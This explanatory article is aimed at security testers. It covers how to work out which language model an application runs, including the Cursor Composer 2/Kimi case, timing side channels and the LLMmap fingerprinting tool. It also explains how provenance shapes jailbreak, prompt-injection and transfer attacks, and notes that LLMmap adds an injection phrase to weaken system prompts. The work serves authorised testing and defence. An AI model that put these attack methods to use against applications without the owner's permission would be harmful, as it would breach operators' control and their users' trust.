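# Identifying whether an application runs an open-weight or a proprietary model, and how that changes which attacks apply

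## What does it mean to run an open-weight or a proprietary model, and why does a tester ask?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its abilities depend mostly on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers as files that anyone can download. Developers of proprietary models keep them private and sell access to the model over the internet. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and search tools on both kinds, and users usually cannot tell which kind they are using.

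Security testers, whom companies pay to attack their applications before criminals do, often don't know at first which model an application runs, who made it, or which earlier model it descends from. They want to know these facts, called the model's provenance, because they affect what an attacker can do. An attacker who can download the model can study it in private for months, while one who can't has to use it through an interface whose owner may be watching.

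### From the chat box to the model and back

The application layer is everything between the user and the model. When a customer asks an online bookshop's support assistant "Where is my order?", the shop's software puts a system prompt in front of the question. This is a standing text that the customer never sees, and it sets the assistant's name, tone and limits. The software may also look up documents that seem relevant, such as the returns policy, and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It may give the model tools, such as a function that finds a parcel by its order number. Filters may check the question on the way in and the answer on the way out. Sampling settings, such as the "temperature", control how much chance enters the choice of each word.

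The serving stack sits behind it and consists of the software and hardware that run the model and return its output. The stack splits the text into tokens (words and pieces of words), calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The text then passes back through the filters, and the customer reads that the parcel is in Leeds.

The bookshop may own the serving stack, rent it, or buy answers from a company that buys them from someone else. Such chains can be long. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US advisory on the mass copying of American models' answers, describes routes through cloud providers, third-party aggregators that hide who is asking, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". Any company in the chain can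 practise model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one advertised, for some or all requests. The bookshop may then be as mistaken as its customers about which model it uses.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), a paper on a tool that identifies models from their answers, treats the application as a black box. The tester can send questions and read the answers, but doesn't know the model's version or the system prompt, sampling settings and retrieval around it. The same model can sound quite different in two applications, and similar instructions from operators can make two different models sound alike.

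### Open-weight, open-source and proprietary

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. The developer of a proprietary model keeps its weights private, and others use the model through a hosted service, normally an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another).

People often call open-weight models "open-source", but strictly speaking this is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an AI system to come with its parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. When volunteers tested existing models against this definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because components were missing or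 the legal terms were incompatible, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. The organisation says these results are not certifications. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of the leading models people call open source are only open-weight.

Access to the training data hardly matters to an attacker, who can run a copy of the model and examine its internals with only the weights and the code to run them. It matters more to a tester who wants to explain a flaw, because without the data the tester often can't tell whether a strange behaviour came from a mistake, a bad source or someone who planted it.

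A developer can also publish a proprietary model's weights later, but, as Tse and colleagues stress, nobody can withdraw weights once people have downloaded them. A tester may therefore find a model that its developer has replaced or disowned still running on somebody's server, with every weakness outsiders have since found in it.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller set of examples and for a particular task. The published model it starts from is called the base model, whether or not that model was already trained to follow instructions, and the result is called a fine-tuned derivative.

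### Six cases

These definitions classify models, but a tester examines a deployment, which involves both who publishes the weights and who runs them. The following six cases cover most deployments. The "operator" is the company that runs the application.

| What the application runs | Who holds the weights in use | The closest thing a tester can obtain | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
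| Published weights on the operator's own servers | The operator, and anyone who downloads them | The same weights | The operator |
| Published weights on a hosting company's servers | The host, and anyone who downloads them | The same weights, and often an account with the same host | The host; the operator can switch models or leave |
| A private fine-tuned derivative of a public base model | The operator or its supplier | The base model | Whoever did the fine-tuning |
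| A proprietary model | The developer and perhaps its cloud partners | Paid access to the same model | The developer |
| A proprietary model, fine-tuned through its provider | The provider | Paid access to the model without the fine-tuning | The provider, and the operator for its own fine-tuning |
| A router that sends requests to several models | Several companies | A mixture of the above, once the tester knows the members | The router's owner and each model's holder |

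A hosted model can be open-weight or proprietary, though people often assume it is proprietary. A tester who sees the bookshop's server send its questions to a big cloud company learns who runs the model, but very little about whether its weights are public.

Private derivatives of open-weight models are awkward for a tester, who can get the original model but not the modified version. They are probably common. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, describes fine-tuning as organisations' most common use of open models, though it gives no figures. A derivative may also carry another name, as Cursor's coding model Composer 2 did. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned, in the report of its joint investigation with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename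 it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Fine-tuning through a provider creates a similar gap for proprietary models. The operator uploads examples, and the provider trains and hosts a fine-tuned version that only the operator's account can query directly. Anyone can buy access to the standard version, but it may not behave the same way on the point being tested.

Routers also make test results harder to interpret. An operator may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or switch providers when one is down. If an attack on such an application works one time in five, the cause may be random sampling, or one request in five may be reaching a model with a weakness the others lack.

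### What access allows

White-box access means access to a model's weights and internal computations. Suppose a tester wants the bookshop's assistant to begin its answers with "Ahoy", a harmless stand-in for worse goals. With the weights on their own computer, the tester can calculate how much each part of the question raises or lowers the probability of "Ahoy", change the question to raise that probability, and repeat.

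Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and read outputs. The same tester now has to reword the question, check whether "Ahoy" appears, and repeat. Each attempt costs money and is logged.

A transfer attack is prepared on one model and then used on another. The tester finds a wording that produces "Ahoy" on a downloaded model and pastes it into the bookshop's chat box, hoping that the two models are alike enough for it to work there too. Attackers care about provenance because, if they can identify the application's model, or that model's parent, they know which one to download for practice.

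Those terms describe the attacker's access, whereas "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" describe what the attacker is trying to do, which can be attempted with any level of access. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its safety training should prevent. For example, if a developer has trained a model never to insult anyone, and a user gets it to write an insult by asking for a scene in which two pirates quarrel, that is a very mild jailbreak.

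In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's or user's wishes. For example, the bookshop's assistant might summarise reviews, one of which contains a line telling any AI system to finish with a pancake recipe. If the summary ends with a recipe, the injection has worked. When the target is an agent, meaning a model that can act through tools, people also call this agent hijacking, and the results can be much more serious. MITRE uses "prompt injection" more broadly to include instructions that the attacker types in directly as a user.

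A jailbreak attacks the behavior the developer trained into the model, so knowing which model an application runs helps a tester a great deal. It helps less with prompt injection, because the damage an injection can do depends at least as much on the application layer, meaning what the assistant reads and which tools it can call afterwards.

### How the ATLAS catalogue treats model identity

MITRE's ATLAS has an entry called "Discover AI Model Family", which says an attacker may learn a model's general family from documentation, or by sending the model carefully constructed examples and classifying it by its responses. According to the entry, knowing the family helps the attacker find ways to attack and tailor them. Three other entries cover what may come next, and prompt injection has a separate entry.

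| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Kinds of AI system | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover AI Model Family | Works out the family from documents or responses | Predictive, generative, agentic | Feasible |
| White-Box Optimization | Refines an input with full access to the target | Predictive | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Optimization | Refines an input by querying the target | Predictive | Demonstrated |
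| Black-Box Transfer | Refines an input on stand-in models, then uses it on the target | Predictive | Demonstrated |
| LLM Prompt Injection | Gives the model instructions that override its original ones | Generative, agentic | Realized |

The last column rates the evidence for each entry, using a scale explained in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack by friendly testers) or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident. Identifying the model family therefore has the weakest rating of the five entries. This could mean that attackers seldom try it, or equally that nobody notices when they do, since a few odd questions to a chatbot leave little to investigate.

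Of the three attack methods, MITRE ranks white-box optimisation as the most effective against the model in question. Black-box optimisation requires much less access, but it is generally less effective and needs more queries, and the victim may be monitoring the interface. If the stand-in models used for a transfer attack are close enough to the target, the attack "should generalize from one to another", but MITRE does not specify how close they must be.

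MITRE has tagged the three entries in the table's third column for predictive AI only, meaning systems such as image classifiers and malware detectors. The worked example in their parent entry is an image that a classifier gets wrong. The ranking is plausible for chatbots too, and the reasoning carries over, but applying it to language models requires measurements on language models.

### The comparison with operating systems

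Network testers have done something similar for decades. Before attacking a server, they identify its operating system by sending it unusual packets of data and studying the replies. Pasquini and colleagues draw this parallel and list details that differ between operating systems: the default lifetime of a packet, the size of the window for incoming data, and the handling of malformed packets. Together, these differences form a fingerprint. A language model's fingerprint is a pattern in its behaviour that distinguishes it from other models.

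Like identifying a server's operating system, identifying a language model narrows a long list of conceivable attacks to a short list of likely ones. The methods are less alike, since a server's network software usually answers the same packet in the same way, whereas a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and its operator can change how it responds with a paragraph of instructions. The results also differ, because an exact operating-system version leads to a list of known bugs, each either present or patched, while a model's name leads to attacks that work some percentage of the time.

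### Why a tester asks

The simplest reason to identify the model is to save time, since a test lasts only days or weeks and some weaknesses are specific to particular models. Pasquini and colleagues mention "glitch tokens", odd strings that make certain models behave erratically, and trying one model's glitch tokens on another would waste time. Other weaknesses affect many applications at once. MITRE notes that many systems rely on the same few models, so an attacker can find a jailbreak through a model's own API and then look for applications that use that model. A tester who knows the model can check its published weaknesses first.

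This reason has limits. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, advises readers of its guide to testing generative AI to start from how the application is used, for example with prompt injection for a public chatbot or data leakage for a system that handles sensitive intellectual property. It treats flaws in the model separately from flaws in the surrounding system, such as exposed data. A tester can find out whether the bookshop's assistant reveals other customers' addresses without knowing which model it runs.

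Knowing the model also lets a tester rehearse attacks away from the live system. Attackers value this because, as MITRE observes, a check on an offline copy is hard to detect, while honest testers value it because the live assistant serves real customers and may be able to issue real refunds. A tester can run an open-weight model on their own machine. For a proprietary model, Pasquini and colleagues suggest using the provider's API directly, because such APIs typically don't limit the number of prompts. That advice was optimistic and is now dated. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic now cuts quotas and bans accounts when it suspects someone of extracting its models' abilities in bulk. Thousands of near-identical test prompts could well look like extraction. With either kind of model, the rehearsal leaves out the bookshop's system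 prompt, filters and tools, so the tester still has to confirm the result on the real application.

The type of model also affects how easily an engineer can reproduce the tester's finding. A report that says only that the assistant did something bad is of little use, especially since sampling makes answers vary. If the report names the exact version and the weights are public, the engineer can load the same file, keep the settings constant and run the test a thousand times. With a proprietary model, the engineer may not be able to test the same version, because the developer can change or retire it before the problem is fixed.

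Who makes that repair also depends on the deployment. The company that hosts a proprietary model can correct a flaw for all its customers at once. For open weights, Tse and colleagues write, a corrected version helps only if downstream developers adopt it, and nothing ensures that they will. Products that share a base model also share its unrepaired flaws. The fault may also lie with the operator. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. If a derivative answers a question it should refuse, a tester will want to try the same question on the base model. If the base model refuses, the fine-tuning is the most likely cause, and complaining to the base model's developer will probably achieve nothing.

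The remaining reason is the growing paperwork around AI systems. In May 2026 France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, welcomed a set of minimum requirements for an AI "bill of materials", a list of a system's components. Its Italian and German counterparts had negotiated the requirements in a G7 working group. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents them as guidance on what organisations can reasonably expect from such a list. SecurityWeek reports that the list should give each model's name, version, producer, licence and hash, among other things. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An operator that runs published weights can compute the hash to check its copy, but one that rents a proprietary model has no file to check and has to take the provider's word.

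In the United States, the rules are mostly still drafts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause in March 2026. It would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used in performing a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. That wording alone doesn't make clear whether a model qualifies if a Californian company fine-tuned it from Chinese weights. After industry objected, GSA revised the clause heavily and by June was seeking comments on the new version, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

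Congress has addressed model ancestry more directly. Zhou describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would bar the Defense Department from using certain Chinese models and their "derivative models", including those made from them by fine-tuning or merging. A House bill, H.R. 10670, would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on restricted models. Neither was law in mid-October 2026. If either passes, suppliers will need to know their models' ancestry as well as their names, which many buyers could not currently state. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner, whose recommendations include a group headed "Know What Is Running", found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

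### Permission, and asking first

A tester needs the owner's permission to try to identify the model behind someone else's application. Pasquini and colleagues say that anyone using their tool for doing this should have explicit permission from the application's owners, since unauthorised probing could breach privacy policies or confidentiality agreements. They ran their experiments only on applications they controlled.

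A tester who has permission can usually ask the operator which model the application runs, and should do so before sending prompts to find out. An operator that hosts its own model can quickly look up the file name, and one that rents a model can check its contract and invoices. The congressional investigators also asked, learning about the Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker Anysphere through document requests and briefings. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the uses included customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

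The tester still needs to check the owner's answer. A bookshop that bought its assistant from a vendor may know only the vendor's brand name for the model, and the vendor may know only what its reseller wrote on the invoice.

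## What can be learned without studying the model's answers?

A tester can check the owner's account of the model without relying on anything the model writes, including what it says when asked its name. The available evidence ranges from the operator's files, which can settle the question, to the speed at which words appear on the screen, which almost never does.

### The operator's records

An operator that runs its own model has the weight file, the configuration that specifies which file to load, and usually a log of changes. These show which model the application runs, at least at the time of inspection, but may not show which model it was derived from. Fine-tuning a model or compressing its weights to save memory changes the file's hash, so a model may derive from a published one even if its hash matches none. The tester then needs the training records, which should name the checkpoint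 (a saved set of weights) that the training started from.

If the operator rents its model, the contract and invoices show only what it ordered, which may differ from what it receives. Bruckner (2026) writes that in recent audits a substantial fraction of commercial services deviated from the vendor's reference weights. Outsiders can't see the contract or invoices unless the operator shares them.

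The House committees' report of November 2026 draws on material of this kind from three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, on servers in the United States. Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Cursor's Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash listed 25 Chinese model families, counting only deployments that had cost it $5,000 or more to run. That count leaves out smaller uses, and a family can contain many models.

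The committees found such use hard to trace because a company can download weights without dealing with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so an auditor looking for such payments would find none. The report also says Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's automated system may fetch the same file a thousand times while another company downloads it once and serves millions of customers.

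The report argues for a policy, and the chairmen behind it took a side early. The House Select Committee on China's press release announcing it, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says in its headline that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. When the inquiry opened in April, the chairmen were already saying that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices threatened critical infrastructure, according to *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The details about each company are more reliable than the conclusions about danger because they come largely from the companies' own documents and briefings. The report covers only three chosen companies, which it calls "illustrative, not exhaustive", so it can't show how common the practice is.

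Two of its 12 recommendations would help a tester directly: a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials. Others would bar Chinese models from federal systems and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The White House and the Treasury have discussed a simpler measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

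An inventory of models also goes out of date quickly. Gogia, an industry analyst quoted on longform.social, says a bill of materials should record the base model, the history of its derivatives, the datasets and where the model is hosted. He adds that companies must keep updating it because these systems can change in production without a new purchase. For example, the bookshop's engineers could replace one free model with another without needing approval from the purchasing department.

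### Documentation and licence notices

A company's public documents may identify the model behind its product. Technical reports sometimes name the base model, privacy policies often list the companies that process customers' data, and many open licences require a notice crediting the original developer. A clear statement in any of these is good evidence, because a company has little reason to falsely claim that its product is based on somebody else's model.

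Privacy policies and licence notices can mislead, mostly because companies leave out details or forget to update them. A privacy policy that lists a cloud company shows only where the data goes. A licence notice may belong to a small model that searches the bookshop's catalogue, while a different model writes the replies. The notice may also stay up after the company has stopped using the model it describes.

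The wording of an announcement can show that a product is built on an existing model, even if the model isn't named. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it didn't name an underlying model, but it credited part of the improvement to "continued pretraining", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training, so continuing it requires a model that already exists.

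### Model identifiers and the Composer 2 case

Software that requests an answer from a model usually has to name the model in the request. This identifier is often very informative, if the tester can see it. A desktop program like Cursor sends its requests from the user's own computer, where the user can inspect them. The bookshop's customers can't see the requests to the model, because their browsers connect only to the bookshop's server, which then contacts the model.

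Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own coding model, with what it called "frontier-level coding intelligence", at a fraction of the price of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Within hours, VentureBeat reports, a developer who goes by Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that displays messages as they pass. There Fynn found this identifier:

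`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Most of the model ID is easy to read. The first part is Anysphere's account, and "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. "rl" is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. "0317" is probably a date, 17 March, and "fast" matches the quicker of the two versions that Cursor sold. Fynn advised Cursor to "at least rename the model ID". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again.

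An identifier could be an old label that somebody left in place, so a check of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, is useful support. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, by cozypet, reports that Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, examined Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. Du concluded that Composer 2 was almost certainly Moonshot's own model with further training.

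Cursor then confirmed it. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. VentureBeat, however, thought Cursor might not at first have met the licence's attribution requirements.

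The Decoder credits Moonshot's staff with the discovery, but VentureBeat and the House report credit an outside developer. The sources also disagree about the one-quarter figure, which The Decoder describes as a share of the pretraining and VentureBeat as a share of all the computing. Neither share measures how much of Kimi's behaviour survived.

Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May. This time Cursor said in its announcement that it had started from "the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5". Cursor's own later training accounted for 85 percent of the total computing, according to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*. A tester could learn the base model from the announcement but not from the menu in which users choose a model, where it is listed as "cursor-composer-2-5".

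Composer 2 is derived from Kimi, an open-weight model, but in most ordinary senses it is Cursor's own. Cursor says it did most of the training, and it sells the model under its own name without publishing the weights. If a tester asks Cursor's staff whether the model is theirs, the staff may honestly say yes without mentioning Kimi. It is better to ask which weights the training started from.

Other identifiers may be much less helpful. An operator can call its model "assistant-prod", and a name such as "latest" can point to different models in different months. A company that resells access can report whatever name the customer expects.

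### Token counts

Tokenizers differ between model families. One may treat "bookshop" as a single token while another splits it into "book" and "shop", and the differences tend to be larger in code, rare words and languages other than English. Many APIs report the number of tokens in each request because they charge by the token. A tester who can see these figures can run the same texts through publicly available tokenizers and look for matching counts.

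The hidden system prompt adds to every token count, but the tester can largely remove its effect by subtraction. If the system prompt and formatting take up *c* tokens and a message takes up *T*, the API reports *c* + *T*. Subtracting the counts for two messages sent under the same conditions cancels *c* and leaves *T*₁ − *T*₂. Several tokenizers could give the same difference by chance, but a few dozen varied texts will usually separate them. The method fails if the application uses retrieval to add different documents to each message.

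A matching token count normally points to a family of models. Fine-tuning usually leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so Kimi K2.5 and a model trained from it can split text identically, and the count can't distinguish them. Developers also borrow each other's tokenizers for models they train from scratch. A mismatch doesn't rule a model out, because a company between the user and the model may calculate the count with its own tokenizer for billing.

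The method also requires token counts, which many testers can't see. Operators can see them on their bills and developers in API responses, but the bookshop's chat box shows the customer only the answer.

### Error messages

An error message may include the name of the serving software, the hosting company or the model, or a limit such as the maximum number of tokens the model accepts. Anyone who triggers an error can see these details if the application passes the message on, but a carefully built application shows a generic apology instead and keeps the details in its logs.

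An error message may come from any layer between the user and the model, and its format is weak evidence of who made the model. Many serving programs copy the format of OpenAI's API so that customers can switch without rewriting their software. Fynn was testing an OpenAI-compatible address at Cursor when the Kimi identifier appeared, according to cozypet. An error in OpenAI's format from that address would have wrongly suggested that OpenAI made the model.

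Context limits can mislead in the same way. Kimi K2.5 has a context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) of 256,000 tokens, while Composer 2.5, which is built on it, accepts up to 200,000, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A tester who searched for open models with a limit of exactly 200,000 would have missed Kimi K2.5. Operators often set a lower limit to save money, so a reported limit is more useful for ruling out models that can't reach it than for identifying the exact model.

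### The timing of the output

Many applications show an answer while the model is still generating it. The time between tokens depends partly on the model, since a larger one does more calculations per token. Anyone who receives the answer or watches the network can measure this timing, because encryption hides the words but not the size and arrival time of each packet. Most of the timing information is lost if the application withholds the answer until a filter has checked all of it.

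Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, tested whether these gaps can identify a model. They first ran 16 small open-weight models on one machine and found that each had its own pattern. They then collected about 3,000 seconds of traffic from each of ten proprietary models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They used this traffic to train a classifier to assign each new sample to one of the ten models, based on 36 features of the packets' timing and size.

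The classifier's F1 score combines how often it was right when it named a model with the share of that model's samples it found. The score was 85 percent on traffic from a different day, 74 percent when the training data came from Qatar and the test data from Sweden, and 71 percent through a VPN. Many of the mistakes were between models from the same company, so the method often finds the right developer even when it picks the wrong model. A tester may only need to know the developer.

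The measurements on the small models show how a network affects the pattern. Each cell gives the average gap in milliseconds, with the standard deviation (the typical spread around that average) in brackets.

| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet, Qatar to Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2.9 (0.4) | 3.2 (5.7) | 57.0 (100.9) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 7.0 (0.6) | 7.3 (6.0) | 124.2 (184.2) |
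| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 9.9 (0.7) | 10.3 (6.9) | 176.0 (306.1) |

On one machine, a few gaps between tokens are enough to tell these models apart. Over the internet, the spread of the gaps is larger than their average, and Alhazbi and colleagues concluded that simple timing comparisons are probably impractical there. Variable delays and packets that carry several tokens at once distort the gaps. A constant delay would not, because it shifts every packet equally. Bundling probably explains most of the rise in the average gaps, including an 18-fold rise for a reader in Sweden, since the reader's location doesn't change how fast the model writes.

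Hardware changes are a harder problem. The small models took 3 to 10 milliseconds per token on a graphics processor and 20 to 140 on an ordinary one, so changing the machine can affect timing more than changing the model. Alhazbi and colleagues respond that operators seldom change hardware in production, and that one can recalibrate the classifier when they do. But recalibration requires samples from a known model on the new hardware, and an outside tester knows neither the model nor the hardware.

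A larger experiment reached higher accuracy under easier conditions. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on one server and identified them from encrypted traffic with 97.7 percent accuracy. Timing alone gave 66.5 percent. Most of the information came from bursts (runs of packets travelling in the same direction), especially their sizes. The size of the smallest burst in an answer varied little for each model but often differed between models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that records added by the serving stack may cause this. Some serving programs repeat the model's name in every message, and a longer name makes a longer packet, so part of the accuracy may depend on names that an operator could easily change.

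They therefore describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole serving system. Their classifier could separate two models built on the same Qwen base, but it most often confused two models with different architectures. Adding instructions around the user's question, as nearly every real application does, cut accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 percent.

The timing of a model's output also depends on the question. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used timing to tell which of two questions a user had put to an OpenAI model. They recognised half the cases without a false alarm. Some serving stacks produce predictable text faster, so the same model may show different timing when counting to fifty than when listing fifty random numbers. A tester should therefore compare timings only for the same question.

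Timing is more useful for noticing that something has changed. *Time Will Tell*, another study of timing attacks, accounts for varying server load by sending a request every minute and taking the median of five. An operator could monitor a rented model similarly. If the timing changes and doesn't change back, the provider may have replaced the model or just bought faster machines, and the operator has good reason to ask which.

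## How do a model's answers give away which model it is?

When the records are missing and the network traffic is ambiguous, the tester can still examine the model's answers. The easiest test is to ask the bookshop's assistant which model it is. Most models answer, but often incorrectly.

### Asking for the name

A language model can't look up its own file name. It answers "What model are you?" as it answers everything else, with words that its training data and the system prompt make likely. While building LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues collected examples of models that gave the wrong name or maker. These are some of them:

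| Model | Actual developer | Name or maker it gave |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat | ChatGPT |
| Phi-3 mini | Microsoft | GPT-4 |
| Gemma 7B | Google | LaMBDA, ChatBox |
| Qwen2 7B | Alibaba | DeepMind |
| Aya 23 8B | Cohere | Coral |

All six are open-weight models, but the first three named proprietary models from OpenAI. A tester who believed those three answers would have got the name wrong and also mistaken an open-weight model for a proprietary one. Such errors usually occur because developers train new models on text that other models wrote, typically OpenAI's. If that text includes sentences such as "I am ChatGPT", the new model learns to produce them too. Aya named Coral, another model from its own developer, Cohere.

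Newer models still misidentify themselves. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 current models to identify themselves, ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 replies gave the exact model. That is a strict standard, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash got even its developer wrong, calling itself GPT-4o mini all ten times. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misstate their developer mostly name Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

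Some models do much better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes a test of four reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave the correct family in 314 of 320 trials, though never the exact model. These answers are of limited use to a tester because other models name the same three companies by mistake. An OpenAI model would probably answer "I was made by OpenAI", but so would a fair number of models that OpenAI didn't make. A reply that names an obscure developer is probably better evidence, since few other models will have learned to give the same answer.

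The operator can also override the reply. If the bookshop's system prompt says that the assistant is called Paige, it will tell customers that its name is Paige. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models identity questions 500 times each and got only the family and developer, never the size. A system prompt that assigned a false identity usually worked, but occasionally it failed in a revealing way, as when a model replied that it was "trained by Mistral AI, not Meta AI".

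Repeatedly revising the questions doesn't help much. In *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025), one model wrote questions, a second scored the replies, and the first used the scores to revise its questions. This method identified the right model among 14 candidates 31.6 percent of the time, and it never correctly identified Qwen.

A model's answer about itself can help identify it even if the answer is false, as long as it is consistent. Phi-3 mini called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3 medium correctly answered "Phi", so a tester can use the false reply to tell them apart. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, using a phrase that Pasquini and colleagues saw from no other model. Asking "Who created you?" gave more consistent results than "What's your name?", presumably because operators rename their assistants more often than they invent a maker for them.

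### How LLMmap works

To identify the model, LLMmap sends the application eight fixed questions. A small neural network then compares the replies with those from known models in its training data.

A good question has to meet two requirements. Different models should answer it differently, and one model should answer it in much the same way whatever application surrounds it. Let *d* be a measure of how different two answers are, and let *M*(*q*) be model *M*'s answer to question *q*. The first requirement is to make this average large:

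E[ *d*( *M*(*q*), *M*′(*q*) ) ], taken over pairs of different models *M* and *M*′

Now let *s* stand for one application's settings, meaning its system prompt, sampling settings and any retrieval. The second requirement is to make this average small:

E[ *d*( *s*(*M*(*q*)), *s*′(*M*(*q*)) ) ], taken over pairs of settings *s* and *s*′ around the same model

A question helps identify a model if different models answer it differently and the same model answers it consistently. "What is two plus two?" doesn't help because every model answers "four". A request for a poem doesn't help either, because the poems differ between models but also differ each time the same model writes one.

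Pasquini and colleagues assembled about 50 promising questions, some handwritten and some generated with ChatGPT. A simple search then selected eight, each time adding the question that most improved the network's accuracy. This method can select a question that is weak on its own if it separates two models that the others confuse.

The eight questions fall into a few groups. Some are about the model's identity. Others are about its training, such as the size of its training data, and the model often makes up an answer but tends to give the same one each time. One is a request that a safety-trained model should refuse, which is useful because models word their refusals differently and system prompts rarely change the wording. Others are about topics, such as climate change, on which developers train models to take a clear position. One mixes several languages, so the model has to pick one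 for its reply. Pasquini and colleagues also put a prompt-injection phrase before some questions to weaken the system prompt's influence, which raised accuracy by four percent in one comparison.

The identification itself takes three steps:

1. A ready-made embedding model converts each question and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
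2. A small transformer, the type of network that language models also use, combines the eight question-and-reply pairs into one list of 384 numbers. The order of the questions makes no difference.
3. A final layer converts this list into a score for each known model, and the highest score wins.

The trained part of the network takes up about 30 megabytes and runs on an ordinary computer.

Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on simulated applications built around 42 models, with 75 settings for each model. They used 60 system prompts and a range of temperatures, and about a fifth of the applications used retrieval or told the model to reason step by step. They then tested the network on applications whose system prompts and templates it had not seen. It identified the right model 95.3 percent of the time with all eight questions, and about 90 percent of the time with the first three.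 Accuracy was still about 90 percent with 30 ordinary requests picked at random from a public collection of everyday tasks.

The weakest result was for Meta's Llama 3 70B, at about 85 percent. The network often confused it with Smaug, Abacus AI's fine-tuned version, which gets most of its behaviour from Llama.

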